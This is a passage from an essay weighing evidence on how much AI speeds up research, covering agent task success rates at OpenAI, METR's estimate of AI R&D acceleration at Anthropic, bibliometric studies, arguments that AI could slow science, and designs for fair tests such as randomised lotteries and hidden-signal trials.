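| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due, and likely to be late |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries | From 2028 | Met early in mathematics |
| Genesis Mission: doubled research productivity | About 2035 | Not yet testable |
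| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Not yet testable |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of technology in a decade | No fixed date | Not yet testable |

The forecasts that have come true are about when AI would gain an ability or make a first discovery. Forecasts about how fast a whole field would move are all still unresolved. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its effect on science, but the first error doesn't imply the second.

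### Inside the AI companies

If AI is speeding up any research, it should be speeding up AI research, because the work happens on computers and the researchers have the newest models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's staff use AI agents. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

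The share of tasks an agent can do doesn't show how much it shortens research, because people still have to check its work and redo the tasks it fails. Suppose researchers spend half their time on tasks they can give to an agent, and each task would take a person three hours. With the agent, someone spends half an hour checking the work and redoes the task if the agent failed. At a success rate of 46%, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours of a person's time.

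| Agents' success rate | Human time per task | Speedup of all the researcher's work |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.03 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.17 |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 1.71 |

In this example, doubling the success rate makes researchers about 14% faster. A project's calendar time falls by less if it includes waiting for experiments to run.

The share can also understate the benefit, because an agent that does nearly all of a task but needs one hint does not count as finishing it unaided. In the six months before September, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the rise since March.

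Measures of activity have grown much faster. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the November charts show about an eightfold rise in code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher. If experiments are the bottleneck, most of the extra code may not be producing extra findings, though it could still help by making each experiment more informative. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress probably would not keep up with these measures.

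### A measured speedup at Anthropic

The closest thing to a measured compression factor comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They tracked the company's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that the current pace on well-specified tasks is about twice the earlier one.

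METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so the compression factor is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The factor is lower than two because it compares Anthropic's current pace with the pace it would have reached without AI, rather than with its old pace.

Even 1.7 is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and companies may have tuned their models to its benchmarks. At Anthropic's request, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*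 (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the case.

The result still surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though its authors found that progress was slower than forecast on most of its other measures.

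Some Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and in May it had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026). But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that researchers can gain a lot from AI while the company gains much less.

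Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that better models come from both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. The required speedup rises further as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

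On this reasoning, a field moves only twice as fast when its researchers work ten times as fast. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and experiments. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, researchers would have to speed up more than tenfold to double the field's pace.

### Papers and topics

Researchers studying science as a whole have mostly measured papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers reported research that used AI. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six fields, including physics, biology and medicine.

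Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. Research using AI also moves towards areas that already have plenty of data.

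The threefold difference in papers doesn't show that research sped up threefold. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that these findings are associations, which don't show that AI caused the difference. Productive scientists with large laboratories may have taken up AI sooner. Most of the period also came before modern language models, so the "AI" in these papers was often a program that classified images or fitted data.

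Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that scientists who seemed to have started writing with language models went on to post between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. This increase in papers does not necessarily mean that they discovered more.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, better separate cause from coincidence by comparing proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one and so gained less from its predictions. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. AlphaFold therefore broadened research on proteins by drawing biologists towards ones they had neglected.

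But the total rate at which laboratories determine structures by experiment has hardly changed, which undermines the factor of 1.4 that the Innovation Growth Lab's figures implied for AlphaFold's users. Those users may already have been more productive, or may have taken on work that others would have done. Hill and Stein also found no sign yet of more early-stage drug development aimed at the proteins whose structures were newly predicted.

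### The falling productivity of research

Any speedup from AI comes amid a long decline in research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of the US economy's productivity by the number of researchers and found that this ratio had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Growth continued only because the number of researchers rose so much. They found similar declines in areas such as crop yields and computer chips.

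At that rate, research productivity falls by about 41% in ten years. AI would have to make each researcher 1.7 times as productive to cancel the decline, and comparing the first year with the last would then show no improvement. If the Genesis Mission measures productivity in a similar way, doubling it in a decade means reaching 3.4 times the level the trend predicts.

### Whether AI could slow science

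Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI could make this decline worse. The number of papers published each year grew more than 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed level or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. If science is short of attention, careful checking and new theories, a tool that makes papers easier to produce adds more papers without speeding up progress. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam.

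They also expect AI to cause some harm directly. Many scientists use machine learning without knowing its pitfalls, such as accidentally testing a model on data it has already seen, and a review by Kapoor and Narayanan found over 600 papers with such errors. A model that predicts well can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could have used AI to add better and better corrections to their charts, which would have given them less reason to look for a new theory.

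GNoME's untested crystals and OpenAI's unrefereed proofs are examples of output piling up faster than people can check it.

The strongest reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that they describe AI as a tool for people who write papers, while the forecasts are about AI that can do everything a scientist does. Such a system could also read the accumulated papers, repeat the analyses, find the errors and propose a new theory. This has already begun in mathematics, where programs check proofs as well as help to write them, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as progress under any definition. Research could also slow down now and speed up later. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares AI with earlier technologies that affected productivity much later than their advocates had predicted.

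The reply is weaker where testing an idea requires growing a crystal, treating a patient or using a telescope. A more capable AI would produce more ideas worth testing, so the queue for the equipment would grow.

### What a fair test would measure

None of these studies directly measures how much research time has shortened. A direct test would record the time from asking a question to confirming the answer in each field, and compare it with a baseline fixed in advance.

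A measure of research speed has to count the time until a result is confirmed, because timing only the fast stages would miss the slow ones. A-Lab's 17 days, for example, leave out the two years of argument over what it had made. The measure also has to report each field separately, because mathematics and software alone could raise the average a great deal.

The baseline matters just as much, since instruments improve without AI. At Shostak's rate of one doubling every two years, SETI would speed up 32-fold in a decade. A survey that became ten times faster over the next decade would be behind that trend, yet a company could truthfully advertise a tenfold speedup since it introduced AI.

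Researchers would get the most trustworthy baseline by listing their questions first, then drawing lots to decide which ones they may use AI on. In early 2025 METR ran a small experiment of this kind, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. The gap between the programmers' belief and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust estimates like Kosmos's six months per run.

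A comparison of research speed also has to count unanswered questions. Suppose two groups each start with 100 questions. After five years, the group without AI has answered 50, typically in three years each, and the group with AI has answered 30, typically in one. Looking only at answered questions would suggest a threefold speedup, although the AI group has answered fewer. Comparing how long each group takes to reach its first 30 confirmed answers, then its first 50, would avoid this mistake.

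Some questions are too big for a lottery, since nobody will run two large telescopes for decades to compare them, but forecasts could partly fill the gap. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well they do on conditional ones, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election. How long a project would take without AI is also a conditional question. Researchers could test the forecasters by having them predict the results of both halves of a small lottery before using them to set baselines for larger projects.

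SETI could run its own version of the test with hidden signals, as physicists have done with gravitational waves. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added an artificial signal to the detectors' data. Their colleagues noticed it within minutes but spent about six months checking it and preparing a paper, until the organisers revealed in March 2011 that it was fake.

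A SETI team could similarly add signals to the raw data at two observatories, at times and in forms unknown to the searchers, and include some interference like BLC1. Half of the recordings would go to the usual programs and staff, and half to a system run by AI. The organisers would record how many signals each side found, how many false ones it accepted, and how long it took to reach each verdict. The test would measure how much AI shortens the time from a signal's arrival to a verdict, though it could not show whether anyone is transmitting.
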